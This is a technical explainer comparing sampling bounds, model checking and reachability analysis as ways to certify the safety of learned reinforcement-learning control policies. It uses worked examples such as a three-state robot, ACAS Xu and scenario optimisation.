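# Safety guarantees for learned policies: sampling, model checking and reachability analysis compared

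## What a safety guarantee for a learned policy says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Researchers have trained such policies to control humanoid robots and small drones. A policy that earns a high average reward can still occasionally crash the machine it controls, and a short test may not show how often.

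A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement about those failures, together with the assumptions under which it holds. Three families of methods produce guarantees, which differ in kind as well as in strength. Sampling methods run the policy many times and count failures. Model checkers take a finite model of the policy and its environment and compute whether, or with what probability, it satisfies a property. Reachability analysis propagates whole sets of states forward in time and checks that none of them includes an unsafe state.

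### Policies, runs and properties

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. It also has a reward function, which matters for training but hardly at all for safety. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. The policy and the environment running together form the closed loop, in which each action affects the next state and therefore the next action. A sequence of states from the closed loop is a run, also called a trajectory, episode or scenario.

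A robot on a platform makes a small example. It is at the centre (state 2), near an edge (state 1) or fallen (state 0), and it moves between these states with the following probabilities:

| From | To 2 | To 1 | To 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 (near an edge) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 (fallen) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table describes an induced Markov chain. It has no column for actions because the numbers already account for the policy's choices. The robot starts at 2, and we want to know whether it falls within four steps. Since a fall is permanent, checking the state after the fourth step is enough.

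"Do not fall" is an avoid property, the simplest kind of safety requirement. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it formally: from every allowed starting state $s_0$, the state $s_t$ must lie outside the unsafe set at every time $t \ge 0$. A reach-avoid property also requires the robot to get to a goal, staying out of the unsafe set on the way. A robot that never moves may satisfy the avoid property but fail the reach-avoid property because it never gets to the goal. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The avoid property becomes "always not fallen", and the reach-avoid property becomes "not fallen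 until at the goal".

Either property needs a horizon $T$, the number of steps over which it must hold. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, whatever happened before. Its probability of failing is about 0.1 percent over a thousand steps and about 63 percent over a million, and over an unbounded horizon failure is certain. A failure probability therefore means very little unless the horizon is given.

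### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody reports that a policy is safe over $T$ steps. The report could mean any of these:

1. No run fails.
2. In this model, at most a fraction ε of runs fail.
3. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of runs fail.

The claim "no run fails" covers every allowed start and every disturbance in the model, however unlikely. This makes it very strong and sometimes impossible to meet. If the model includes wind gusts of any size, almost no aircraft controller satisfies the claim. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) raise the objection that reachability analysis identifies reachable states without giving their likelihood, so an extremely improbable path to a collision is enough to mark the whole system unsafe.

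A bound on the failure probability in a given model leaves room for such paths. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, define it over the entire run. With ε for the tolerated failure probability, their condition on the policy is

$$P\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The "for all" is inside the probability, so the probability applies to the whole run being safe. Being safe with probability 0.99 at each step is a much weaker condition, because different runs can fail at different steps. When the transition probabilities are known, the left-hand side has a definite value and no confidence level is needed. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the 0.01 in the robot's table should be 0.02, even a flawless computation can give the wrong probability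 for the real robot.

Someone who doesn't have the table of transition probabilities but can watch the robot run can make a safety claim that holds with a stated confidence. *SPoRt*, by Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, gives a typical theorem. If none of N independent runs of a policy in an unknown environment violates the property, then, with confidence 1 − β, a new run violates it with probability at most ε. The theorem doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the new run must come from the same policy, environment and distribution of starting states as the earlier ones. If the N runs came from a simulator, the bound therefore applies to new runs in that simulator, not to runs on the real robot.

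ε and β are both small numbers and both are probabilities, which makes them easy to confuse. They belong to different random events. Writing $V$ for the probability that a new sample violates the requirement, *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) nests one inside the other, in a form that simplifies to

$$P^N\big[\,V \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \beta.$$

The inner probability $V$ concerns future runs. The outer one, $P^N$, concerns the N samples already drawn.

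Suppose a thousand teams certify the same robot, each drawing its own N runs and computing a bound by the same method with β = 0.001. On average, at most one of the thousand bounds is false. A team with a true bound of ε = 0.02 can expect at most two in a hundred of the robot's later runs to fail. A team with a false bound can't tell that it is false, and β doesn't indicate how far the true failure probability exceeds ε. The "99.9 percent confidence" therefore measures how reliably the method produces true bounds, and doesn't mean that the robot is 99.9 percent safe.

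For a fixed policy, the failure probability is one unknown number, and only the bound varies with the sample. When somebody also uses the samples to choose the design, the violation probability of the chosen design is itself a random variable, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes, because another sample would have led to another design. In the sample-size formula that *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives for this kind of problem, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically with 1/β, so a lower failure probability requires many more extra samples than higher confidence does.

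The same nesting occurs in guarantees about training. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm keeps a safety constraint nearly satisfied through K successive updates of the policy, with a probability that falls linearly in K. That probability is over the runs collected during training. The constraint can itself limit a probability, such as the chance of a collision during one run of the current policy.

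### Why a limit on average cost is something else

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses constrained MDPs rather than any of these three claims. In a constrained MDP, each step carries a cost when something undesirable happens, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of a run below a budget $d$. Chen and colleagues point out that this allows every run to contain violations, as long as the average total cost stays within the budget.

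The opposite pattern, many clean runs and a few terrible ones, also passes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, although one run in ten reaches four times that budget. They also found the pattern in trained policies. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task with hazards, constrained policy optimization met the same budget with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also collected far less reward than most of the algorithms it was compared with. The four other algorithms on that task exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs from 47 to 55, so imposing a constraint in training does not guarantee that the finished policy meets it.

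A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two notions are. Let $C$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Since $C$ is at least 1 whenever the run fails,

$$P(\text{run fails}) = P(C \ge 1) \le E[C].$$

A budget of 0.01 therefore bounds the failure probability by 1%, but a budget of 25 gives no useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues use this approach to show that if the expected fraction of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1), the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

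A policy can meet the limit on failure probability without meeting the tightened cost constraint. For example, over a horizon of 1,000 steps, a policy that leaves the safe set at the start of one run in a hundred and never returns has a failure probability of exactly one percent. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 10, a thousand times what the tightened constraint allows. A designer who insists on the cost constraint rejects this policy and loses whatever reward it would have earned, although it meets a one percent limit on failures.

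Discounting weakens the link further. Most training algorithms multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with γ slightly below 1, so that late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues show that the discounted version of the tightened constraint bounds the failure probability by κδ instead of δ, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

With γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7 for a horizon of 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is about 2,300, so a nominal one percent guarantee is meaningless. Dividing the permitted cost by κ restores the guarantee and makes the constraint even stricter.

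With a suitable cost function, expected cost equals the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) represents the probability of reaching the unsafe state as an expected total cost without discounting. For the robot, this means that the step from the edge to the ground has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. A run then has a total cost of 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it does not, so the expected cost is the probability of falling. If every step spent on the ground has a cost of 1 instead, a robot that falls on the third of four steps has a total cost of 2, and the expected cost no longer equals the probability of falling. Whether a published cost limit can be read as a limit on the frequency of failure therefore depends on details of the cost function that a summary may well leave out.

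### Why safe single decisions do not make a safe run

Other work analyses the network alone. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this the open-loop problem. The verifier proves that a given network satisfies a property relating its inputs to its outputs. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a navigation policy faces an obstacle directly ahead, and its sensor readings may be off by a bounded amount. The verifier must show that no reading within that range makes the network choose "forward". This kind of check needs no model of the environment, and its tools are the most mature in the field.

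Checking each decision separately requires someone to specify beforehand which actions are unsafe in which states. Katz and colleagues object that human designers specify these input-output properties without considering the closed loop. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still fail because errors compound over a long run. At the centre of the platform, for example, no single decision leads straight to a fall, so a check of the next step alone would pass every decision there, even though a series of them could lead to the edge. The check can also flag a bad decision in a state that the closed loop never enters.

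The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed the original policy by dynamic programming, and an early prototype compressed the resulting lookup table into 45 small neural networks. Most verification work on these networks concerned open-loop properties, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, advisories that take effect at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision states, one second at a time, through all the states that could have led there, and usually found a counterexample in less than a minute.

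Bak and Tran had rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to make the backward search feasible, so they replayed the counterexamples on the original networks. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. A list of rules about single advisories might not include one that would have caught this error.

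Closed-loop analysis takes more work because it needs a model of the environment and has to track how the environment and the network interact over many steps. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main bottleneck and find no standard benchmarks for it.

### Sound, complete, over-approximate

A method is sound if, under its assumptions, it never reports that an unsafe system is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "cannot tell" is sound, and one that picks a verdict at random is complete.

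Many practical methods give up completeness and use over-approximation, which means computing a set or a bound that is guaranteed to contain the true one and is usually larger. If the enlarged set of reachable states does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true one, and the system is proved safe. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits. The common remedy is to split the starting region into pieces and enclose each more tightly, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

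A computed failure probability can likewise be an upper bound. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into cells, and in some cells the network outputs "up" at one point and "right" at another. They allow either action anywhere in the cell and assume the worse one, so the computed failure probability is never lower than the true one. A result of one percent proves that the true probability is at most one percent, but it doesn't show whether the policy meets a requirement of half a percent.

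A soundness theorem may also apply to a different system from the one somebody wants to deploy. Bak and Tran prove their method sound for a version of the aircraft system with rounded inputs. Under their completeness theorem, repeatedly refining the grid eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original. They add that the original may be unsafe even if the rounded system is safe. A manufacturer relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into the product.

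Falsification, by contrast, searches for a single failing run. A genuine counterexample shows that the policy can fail, but a search that finds none guarantees nothing, as Manganaris and colleagues note. These terms don't fit bounds from sampled runs well. Even when every assumption holds, an unlucky sample can yield a false bound, and the user accepts in advance a probability of up to β that this will happen.

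## Sampled runs: bounds from counting failures

Suppose nobody has the robot's transition table, but a tester can place the robot at the centre of the platform, let it take four steps and note whether it falls. The tester does this 1,000 times and sees no falls. The robot may never fall, or it may fall once in 500 runs on average, with no falls in this test by chance. Sampling methods calculate how high the fall rate could plausibly be, given these results.

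### Runs without a failure

Let $p$ be the true failure probability. One run is clean with probability $1-p$, and N independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is larger than some value ε, a clean test has a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The tester therefore chooses N and β, and takes the ε that satisfies

$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

After a clean test, the tester declares that the failure probability is at most ε. The declaration is false only if $p$ exceeds ε and the policy passes anyway, which happens with probability less than β. Solving for N gives

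$$N = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A bound of $10^{-3}$ with β = $10^{-6}$ takes 13,809 clean runs. At 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05), ln(1/β) is about 3, so N clean runs support a bound of about 3/N. At that confidence, a bound of $10^{-9}$ takes about three billion clean runs. If each run lasts a second, they would take 95 years on one simulator, or five weeks on a thousand.

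The formula includes neither the dimension of the state nor the size of the network, so the three-state robot needs as many runs as a humanoid with cameras and a very large network, although each run of the humanoid takes more computation. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that sampling easily handles models with billions of states. Their sampling tool needs no more memory for a large model than for a small one.

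The formula is valid only if the runs are independent, so a tester can't cut one long run into 1,000 pieces and count each piece as a run. The runs must also come from the same closed loop as the future runs, although SPoRt can allow for a changed policy. The policy must stay fixed throughout testing. Training runs don't count, because training adjusted the policy to do well on them.

### Runs with failures

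Most honest tests of an imperfect policy produce some failures. If $k$ of N runs fail, the bound is the value of ε at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only β:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \beta.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. With $k = 0$ the sum has a single term, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and the zero-failure formula returns.

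The robot's true failure probability over four steps is 0.281 percent. A tester who runs it 1,000 times, without knowing this, gets one of the following results (more than four falls are also possible):

| Falls in 1,000 runs | Chance of this result | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.91% |

Every bound in the table is true, including the one from the test that happened to have no falls, but most are loose. Three falls in 1,000 runs is close to the robot's real rate, yet the tester can claim only that the rate is at most 0.77 percent. With 28 falls in 10,000 runs, the bound would drop to about 0.38 percent.

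Simpler formulas exist, but they can give much looser bounds from the same runs. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, compare the binomial sum with a Chernoff bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$ to the observed failure rate. For ten failures in 100 runs and β = $10^{-6}$, the binomial bound is 30.45 percent and the Chernoff bound is 36.28 percent. The relative gap is much wider when failures are rare. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the Chernoff bound at 95 percent confidence is 3.9 percent, thirteen times the exact bound of 0.30 percent.

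Repeated testing is a bigger problem than a loose formula. A policy that fails in 0.4 percent of runs has a 1.8 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs cleanly and receiving a false bound of 0.30 percent. If a team trains 20 such policies and keeps any that passes, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 31 percent. D'Argenio and colleagues, who test many randomly chosen policies on one model, correct for this by dividing β among the tests. For a bound of $10^{-3}$ at 95 percent confidence, a single policy needs 2,995 clean runs, and each of a hundred candidates needs 7,598, only about 2.5 times as many.

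### Letting the samples choose the design

Engineers often want to use the same samples to choose a design and to certify it. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) showed that this is possible with a method now known as the scenario approach. The designer draws N samples of whatever is uncertain, turns each into a constraint, and picks the design with the best objective value among those that satisfy every constraint. The theory bounds the probability that the chosen design will violate the constraint from a new sample. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the method to feedback controllers.

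Suppose an engineer records 1,000 runs of a delivery robot that should stay close to a planned path, then marks out the narrowest corridor around the path that contains them all. The run that strayed furthest determines the corridor's width, which is its only design variable. Removing any other run would leave the width unchanged.

A support constraint is a sample whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with $d$ design variables has at most $d$ support constraints, however many samples the designer draws. If $N+1$ samples are in random order, the last one can violate the design fitted to the first $N$ only if it is a support constraint for all $N+1$. Every sample is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a violation is at most $d/(N+1)$.

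That probability is an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. Calafiore and Campi turned it into a statement with a confidence level, for which they needed $N \ge d/(\varepsilon\beta) - 1$ samples. With ten design variables, ε = 0.01 and β = $10^{-5}$, this comes to about 100 million. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, reduced the number to 2,942. They proved that, for the violation probability $V$ of the chosen design,

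$$P^N\big[\,V > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The two sides are equal when the problem always has exactly $d$ support constraints, so no tighter bound holds for all convex problems.

The right-hand side is the same binomial sum with $d-1$ in place of $k$, so a design with $d$ variables that satisfies every sample gets the same bound as a fixed policy with $d-1$ failures. For the corridor, $d = 1$, so the chance that a new run leaves it is at most 0.30 percent at 95 percent confidence.

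Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in the plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three variables: slope, height and half-width. With confidence $1 - 10^{-5}$, it contains at least 99 percent of the distribution that produced the points. An earlier formula of the same kind gave a confidence of −47.4 for the same strip, which provides no guarantee because it is negative.

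All this depends on convexity, meaning that a design halfway between two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Many control problems lack this property. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right but cannot go through it. Neural networks lack it too, because averaging the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one. Even a convex problem with 10,000 weights would need more than a million samples for a bound of one percent.

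Without convexity, the number of support constraints may have no limit. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, describe an extreme case in which every sample is a support constraint, so the theorem gives only the trivial upper bound of 1 on a probability.

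### Counting the samples that determined the solution

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) found a way around the missing limit. The designer solves the problem first, and then counts how many samples are enough to reproduce the solution. A small count means that the rest of the data agreed with a design that they had no part in choosing. Geng and colleagues give the resulting bound for $k$ such samples:

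$$\varepsilon(k) = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N \binom{N}{k}}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-k}} \quad \text{for } k < N.$$

For 1,000 samples, three of which determined the solution, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 2.85 percent. Garatti and Campi later developed the theory further in *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2024). The newer formula, as Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, state it, sets $\varepsilon(k) = 1 - t$, where $t$ solves

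$$\frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{m=k}^{N-1} \binom{m}{k} t^{m-k} = \binom{N}{k} t^{N-k}.$$

The same three samples now give a bound of 1.06 percent. This is looser than the 0.63 percent available for a convex problem with $d = 3$ before solving it. Counting afterwards gives a tighter bound when the design has many variables but few samples matter. With 100 variables, the advance bound for a convex problem is about 12 percent, while a count of three still gives 1.06 percent.

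The count can be hard to find. Gallo and colleagues explain that the theorem concerns the optimal solution, which a solver may not find in a non-convex problem. Finding the smallest set of samples that reproduces that solution may require removing samples one at a time and solving the whole problem again each time. A larger set also gives a valid bound, but a weaker one. Since the count can be as high as N, the designer can't calculate beforehand how many samples will be enough. Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties for problems in which the uncertainty enters the constraints as a separate added term. For those problems, they use a simple convex problem to bound the risk of any feasible solution, optimal or not.

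The theory now also covers some learning algorithms, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes using only the examples nearest the boundary. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) treats an algorithm as compressing its data to the few examples that matter, and bounds the probability that a new example would change the compressed set. *Learning by Compression* (2026) estimates this probability as the size of the compressed set divided by N, plus a margin. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) implements the convex theory in free software. The software also computes a lower bound on the risk, under the extra assumption that only one minimal set of samples reproduces the solution.

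For a neural policy that is already trained, a fresh test is usually the better choice because it doesn't require convexity, an optimal solution or a search for the samples that determined the solution. For convex designs, Shang and You combine evidence from the support constraints with evidence from a fresh test. They tried this on a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion. Most of the information came from the support constraints when there were few fresh samples, and from the fresh test when there were many.

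### Conformal prediction gives the same bound

A designer may also throw away some awkward samples, at a price. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, use a 2011 theorem by Campi and Garatti for the case in which the designer discards $k$ of the N samples and fits a convex design to the rest. The violation probability is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

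For the delivery robot, the engineer might ignore the nine runs that strayed furthest and draw the corridor around the other 991. With $d = 1$ and $k = 9$, the factor in front of the sum is 1, and the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 1.6 percent.

Split conformal prediction, a common method in machine learning, produces the same corridor in a different way. The user sets aside N runs for calibration and scores each one, here by its largest distance from the planned path. The threshold is the tenth-largest score. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 = 1,001 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/1,001, or about one percent.

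The figures of one percent and 1.6 percent describe the same corridor and the same data, so the smaller figure does not mean a better corridor. The one percent is an average over the new run and all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so this particular set could still have been unlucky and produced a corridor that is too narrow. The 1.6 percent holds for at least 95 out of 100 calibration sets.

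Lin and Bansal (2024) proved in *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction* that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method in general, not only for the neural approximations of reachable sets that they wanted to check. To their knowledge, this was the first proof of a strong link between the two fields. Switching from one method to the other therefore doesn't make a guarantee stronger. When comparing published guarantees, it is more useful to check whether the stated probability is an average over calibration sets or comes with a confidence level than which method was used.

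### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies the same counting to a formal model that a computer can execute. As D'Argenio and colleagues describe it, a program generates $n$ random runs, evaluates a property on each and returns the sample mean with a confidence interval. An exact model checker, by contrast, has to explore the model's states, and there can easily be too many to explore.

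For an MDP, the program also needs a policy to pick the actions. Gros and colleagues used a trained neural network for this and called the combination deep statistical model checking. They tried it on Racetrack, a grid game in which a vehicle must reach a finish line without hitting a wall and sometimes fails to accelerate as commanded. They also had the full MDP, so they could compute the best possible policy with an exact model checker and compare the network with it.

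#### Stopping early

The formulas so far fix the number of runs in advance. A sequential test lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares a failure rate $p_0$ that the tester would happily accept with a rate $p_1$ that the tester wants to reject. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, the test computes how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$:

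$$L = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With $p_0$ = 0.1 percent, $p_1$ = 0.5 percent and a five percent chance of error in each direction, the policy passes when $L$ falls to 1/19 and fails when $L$ reaches 19. A policy with no failures passes after 734 runs, and each failure delays a pass by about 400 runs. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, the test takes roughly 1,100 runs on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 1,830 runs and allows up to four failures.

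A sequential test saves runs by using a stopping rule that the tester sets beforehand. If the tester recomputes the ordinary binomial bound after every run and stops once the bound looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds. A sequential test also only decides between two failure rates; it doesn't estimate the failure probability.

#### Making rare failures common

Stopping early doesn't help much with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, because nearly every run is clean and a clean run carries little information. Importance sampling changes the simulated environment so that failures become common, and then corrects for the change. Each failing run gets a weight equal to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one:

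$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{Q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

Here $P$ is the original transition probability and $Q$ is the altered one. Adding the weights of the failing runs and dividing by the total number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability.

We can simulate the robot with a 0.5 chance of falling from the edge instead of 0.01, and a 0.5 chance of returning to the centre instead of 0.99. About 138 of 1,000 runs then end in a fall, compared with about three in the original chain. Most of these falls have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate's standard error (its typical deviation from the truth) drops from 0.17 to 0.02 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 56,000 runs for the same precision.

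The calculation requires the transition probabilities, so it cannot be done for a physical robot or a simulator whose random choices nobody can inspect. But the network can remain a black box, because the policy makes the same choices in both chains and its part in the probabilities cancels.

Every failing run must also remain possible in the altered chain. Suppose the tester makes the robot fall every time it comes near the edge. The robot can then never approach the edge, recover, return and fall, as it occasionally does in the original chain. The estimate settles at 0.271 percent instead of 0.281, and more runs will not reveal the error. In a large system, a poor choice of $Q$ can make an important kind of failure so rare that the sample misses it, and the estimate then looks precise but is far too low. The binomial formula no longer applies either, because the runs have unequal weights.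 A confidence statement needs an upper bound on the weights, or an approximation that is reliable only for large samples.

### Fitting a barrier to sampled runs

Singh and Easwaran use sampled runs to find both a region that the policy stays in and a failure probability. They start from the barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that is non-negative at every starting state and, whenever it is non-negative, is still non-negative after the next step. A run that starts in the region where $B \ge 0$ therefore never leaves it. If the region contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe.

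Proving that a function has these properties normally takes a model of the environment. PAS (probably approximate safety) has only a simulator, which returns a cost at each step, so it fits a linear function $B(s) = w \cdot s + b$ to sampled runs. It adds up the discounted cost of each run, discards the $k$ runs whose total exceeds a threshold α, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ on the remaining runs by gradient descent, so that $B$ stays as high as possible after each step. The bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold is

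$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\left[k + \ln\frac{1}{\beta} + \sqrt{\ln^2\frac{1}{\beta} + 2k \ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\,\right].$$

Singh and Easwaran tested PAS in three simulated tasks: steering past a forbidden region, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. In each they trained one policy for longer, which they call safe, and one for a shorter time, which they call unsafe. With 10,000 runs, a confidence of 0.99999 and a threshold of 20, they obtained these lower bounds on the probability of staying within the threshold:

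| Task | Longer training | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.997 | 0.333 |
| Mountain car | 0.824 | 0.303 |
| Cart and pole | 0.984 | 0.141 |

The formula for ε contains N, $k$ and β, but no term for the barrier. A standard Chernoff inequality gives the same expression for $k$ failures in N runs of a fixed policy. The figures in the table are therefore ordinary counting bounds, which a tester could obtain without fitting a barrier. They are also easier to trust because they don't depend on whether a linear function suits the task.

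The fitted regions are useful for showing where the policy goes, but they aren't barrier certificates in the usual sense, because all of them overlap the unsafe region. Even for the better navigation policy, the overlap contains 2,431 sampled states. In the navigation task, a run can also spend two steps in the forbidden region and still count as "safe", because each step there adds a penalty of 10 and the threshold is 20. By the formula, the mountain car's 0.824 corresponds to about 1,560 runs in 10,000 over the threshold.

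The count $k$ must include every violating run. Singh and Easwaran also tried smaller values, which they say give incorrect figures. For the worse navigation policy, $k = 100$ gave a high safety probability even though as many as 8,000 of the 10,000 runs broke the strictest threshold.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses the fitted regions to improve the policy. The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an observation. It then fits two linear barriers in this compressed space, one strict and one lenient. States between the two are tentatively unsafe. The method looks for starting states that are likely to lead there, trains the policy further from those starts, and recomputes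 the bounds.

They tested the method on the cart and pole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001 (their symbol for β). On Ant, the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability fell from 0.11 and 0.41 to 0.09 and 0.18, and on the cart and pole, from 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.10 and 0.15. The same amount of ordinary extra training left the upper bounds at 0.45 and 0.43, so the choice of starting states made a difference. Curriculum adversarial training, an existing method that trains against deliberately disturbed inputs, came close, with upper bounds of 0.24 and 0.19.

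A user who needs a safety guarantee should look at the upper bounds, and those still allow a violation in more than one run in seven. The formula behind the bounds also needs care when failures are rare. For $k$ violations and a barrier with $m$ parameters, it is

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2(k+m-1)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\,\right).$$

With $m = 1$ and no violations, this formula gives a bound of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify. At the same confidence, the binomial sum gives 0.69 percent for 1,000 runs without a violation. With 69 violations, both methods give about ten percent, so the flaw matters much less at the failure rates in these experiments than it would for a policy that almost never fails.

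### Averaging over the starting states

Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled runs, including their starting positions, are representative of the runs after deployment. So far, the robot on the platform has always started at the centre. Suppose that it starts there in 95 runs out of 100 and near an edge in the other five. From near the edge, it falls within four steps with probability 1.19 percent, about four times the probability from the centre. Averaged over these 100 runs, the failure probability is 0.33 percent.

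A tester who samples starts in these proportions gets a bound on the average risk but learns little about the risk near the edge. A user who always places the robot near the edge would face more than three times the average risk, even if the bound is true. The tester can run a separate batch of tests starting near the edge and divide β between the two batches. But if the starting states form a continuous range, no finite number of batches can cover each state separately.

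For the original test, with three falls in 1,000 runs, the tester may therefore write: "With 95 percent confidence, this policy falls within four steps in at most 0.77 percent of runs in this environment, averaged over the distribution of starting states used in the test."

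## Sampled runs after the policy or the environment changes

The robot's certificate states that it falls within four steps in at most 0.77 percent of runs, and it covers one policy, one environment and one distribution of starting states. Any of these can change before anyone uses the robot. Engineers retrain policies to make them faster, customers put robots in new places, and a policy tested in a simulator eventually has to run on a physical robot.

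Suppose the team retrains the policy on the three runs that ended in a fall, replays those runs and sees no falls. The team can't now count 1,000 clean runs and claim a bound of 0.30 percent. The other 997 runs came from the old policy, and they give no bound for the new one, which may fall where the old one didn't. The three replays don't count either, because the new policy was trained on those runs.

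### Choosing a policy and testing it on the same runs

Selecting a policy by its test results can make its failure bound false, even without retraining. Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies that are, unknown to the team, identical copies with a failure probability of 1.5 percent. It runs each copy 300 times and keeps the one with the fewest failures. There is a 66 percent chance that at least one copy has no failures. The upper bound on that copy's failure probability is then 0.99 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is below the true 1.5 percent.

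Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that bounds need a correction when the same runs are also used to choose the best candidate, and point out that earlier work on choosing the least risky controller omitted it. The simplest correction divides β by the number of candidates, as for the randomly chosen policies in the previous section. Here it raises the bound for a clean copy to 2.5 percent, and that bound is correct.

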